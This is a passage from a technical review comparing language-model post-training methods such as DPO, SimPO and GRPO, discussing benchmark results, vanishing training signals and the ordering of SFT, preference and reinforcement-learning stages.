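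Tuning greatly improved some methods. ORPO and ASFT originally had no beta, and adding one raised ASFT's win rate on the summarisation task by 43 points. When a separate SFT stage came first, ORPO worked better without its SFT term, winning 24.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval instead of 13.4%. The extra learning that the SFT term provides after saturation did not help here.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared a wider range of methods on Qwen 2.5 models, using about 240 training runs. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, where the grader accepted only answers in the expected format.

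| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – |

Li attributes GRPO's nine-point lead over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters to online training, but GRPO also uses a different loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of online training. Two similar online methods scored only 39.6% and 5.2% at the same size, so online training is not enough on its own. The table has no GRPO results at 7 billion parameters, so it does not show whether the lead holds in larger models.

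Li also tested 19 alternatives to DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. None was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Gorbatovski and colleagues likewise found that most changes to the loss achieve little, but SimPO's result may reflect its settings. Every method had the same learning rate, and if the shared beta of 0.1 also applied to SimPO, its target would require the preferred response's tokens to be about 148 times as likely on average as the other response's. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, SimPO failed at a factor of only 20. But SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters, so an unreachable target cannot fully explain its poor result at 1.5 billion.

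Some of these differences reflect how the models present their answers. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule but 62.9% when the grader searched more flexibly for the answer. Five methods that were 19 points apart on GSM8K were within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a harder benchmark.

DPO has also slightly outperformed GRPO on at least one narrow task. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes plans for an agent to follow. The agent's success rate was 21% with a DPO-trained planner and 18% with a GRPO-trained one. The suggested reason is that choosing between plans naturally involves comparing pairs, but the three-point difference could easily depend on the settings.

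### Prompts where nearly all responses score alike

None of these averages directly tests the prediction about vanishing gradients. A direct test would be to sort prompts by their initial reward standard deviation, train one model with DPO and another with a policy gradient using the same rewards, and compare their progress on each group of prompts. It is not established whether DPO would make more progress on the prompts with the lowest standard deviation.

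Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments could not show this because each pair consisted of a correct answer and a wrong one. If the sampled answers to a problem were all correct or all wrong, DPO had no pair to learn from and skipped the problem, and GRPO's advantages were all zero. In a later run that mixed mathematics with general instructions, this removed about half of the mathematics problems from each batch. The similar scores of online DPO and GRPO therefore come from problems on which the policy already had mixed results.

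They also found that the policy's choice of each token became much less varied during mathematics training, under both GRPO and online DPO. Less varied responses are more likely to receive the same reward, so the training signal seems able to vanish this way under online DPO too. An entropy bonus did not reliably keep the variety stable.

In Xu and colleagues' APPS experiment, the model often failed to sample a correct program. When it did, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response for DPO. This gave DPO a training signal on problems where a policy gradient based on the same samples would have had none. Even so, the 34-billion-parameter model solved only 3.7% of competition-level test problems with iterative DPO, compared with 3.9% after SFT and 9.1% after PPO.

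PPO may have learned skills on easier problems that it could then use on the hardest ones. Such transfer is impossible in the three-response example because the policy has only one prompt. The solutions from the dataset may also have been too unlike the model's own programs to help, as with the high-quality responses in Tang and colleagues' experiment. It is unclear whether DPO made more progress than PPO on the problems with borrowed solutions, because the results do not separate them from the other problems.

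*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) studies a case where the policy seldom gave the desired answer to its training prompts. The goal was for models to follow a document in the prompt even when it contradicts what they memorised. The main measure is the share of answers that match the document, among those that match either the document or the model's memory. For Qwen2.5-1.5B this was 55.8% before training. Averaged over four runs, DPO raised it by 9.2 points, SFT on conflicting examples by 6.3 and the basic version of GRPO by 0.6.

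Most of the GRPO versions did not directly reward following the document, which could explain this result without a vanishing policy gradient. They trained on ordinary questions, where the basic version raised its own measure of answer quality from 0.442 to 0.563, so its gradient had clearly not vanished. DPO trained on pairs that demonstrated the desired behaviour. Because the comparison is between complete training recipes, it cannot isolate the effect of the loss, the responses or the reward.

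One GRPO version did reward the document's answer on conflicting examples, and it gained only 0.8 points in a single run, which is closer to what the theorem predicts. But when Gupta and Gupta first used supervised training to make the document's answer more common in the samples, the same GRPO recipe added just 0.1 points. If rare answers had been the main obstacle, GRPO should have gained more, provided its reward favoured those answers.

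### DPO in released models

Ivison and colleagues name Mixtral-Instruct, along with Tülu 2 and Zephyr, among the strong early models trained with DPO. At that time DPO was often the last stage of training, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can now follow it.

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, for example, is trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement finetuning. *WildTrace* (2026), which tests methods for detecting a model's training data, reproduces these stages with the 7-billion-parameter model. It trains the base model with SFT for two epochs, the released SFT model with DPO for one epoch, and the released DPO model with GRPO for 450 steps, using groups of eight responses.

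The DPO stage uses a beta of 5, which is 50 times the usual 0.1. If the loss summed log-probabilities over the response, each pair would saturate almost immediately. If it averages them over the response's length, as SimPO does, a beta of 5 on a 200-token response acts like a beta of 0.025 in the summed loss, and pairs saturate fairly late.

*WildTrace* draws its test examples for the GRPO stage only from prompts that had some non-zero advantages during training, because the rewards on any other prompt would have left no trace in the model for a detector to find.

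Running DPO before reinforcement learning does not show that it makes the reinforcement learning more effective, and how much each stage adds is not established. A developer could test this by running the same reinforcement learning from the SFT model and from the DPO model. In theory, DPO could help or hinder. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 10% would reduce the share of groups of eight with no signal from 92% to 43%, while raising it from 90% to 99% would increase that share from 43% to 92%, though there would also be little left to learn.

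An experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues comes closest to such a test, although it used online DPO for every stage. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics alone brought its Math500 score to 58.7%. When preference training on general instructions came first, it lowered the score to 35.0%, and the same kind of mathematics training then raised it to only 54.7%. The opposite order gave a final score of 33.3%, and training on both kinds of prompt at once gave 57.3%. For a developer who wants to keep the gains in mathematics, these results support putting that stage last or mixing the two, but they do not suggest that preference training makes mathematics training more effective.

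Some developers use reinforcement learning whether or not a task has checkable answers. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO at scale on problems with checkable answers, and also trained it on tasks without them. Their own results suggest that online DPO could have performed similarly with less memory per training step, since it needs only two responses per prompt. It is not known how often developers leave out DPO because it performed worse, and how often because they already have a system for reinforcement learning.

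*StatLLaMA* (2026) describes the opposite decision for a model specialised in statistics. Its developers first tried GRPO after SFT, ran into several problems, and switched to DPO. They found DPO more stable and straightforward in theory, and it gave more balanced results in practice. The best DPO version scored 59.0% on GSM8K and became the main candidate for the final stage of finetuning. DPO versions built on other SFT models scored between 57% and 58%, so the choice of SFT model made only a small difference on that test.
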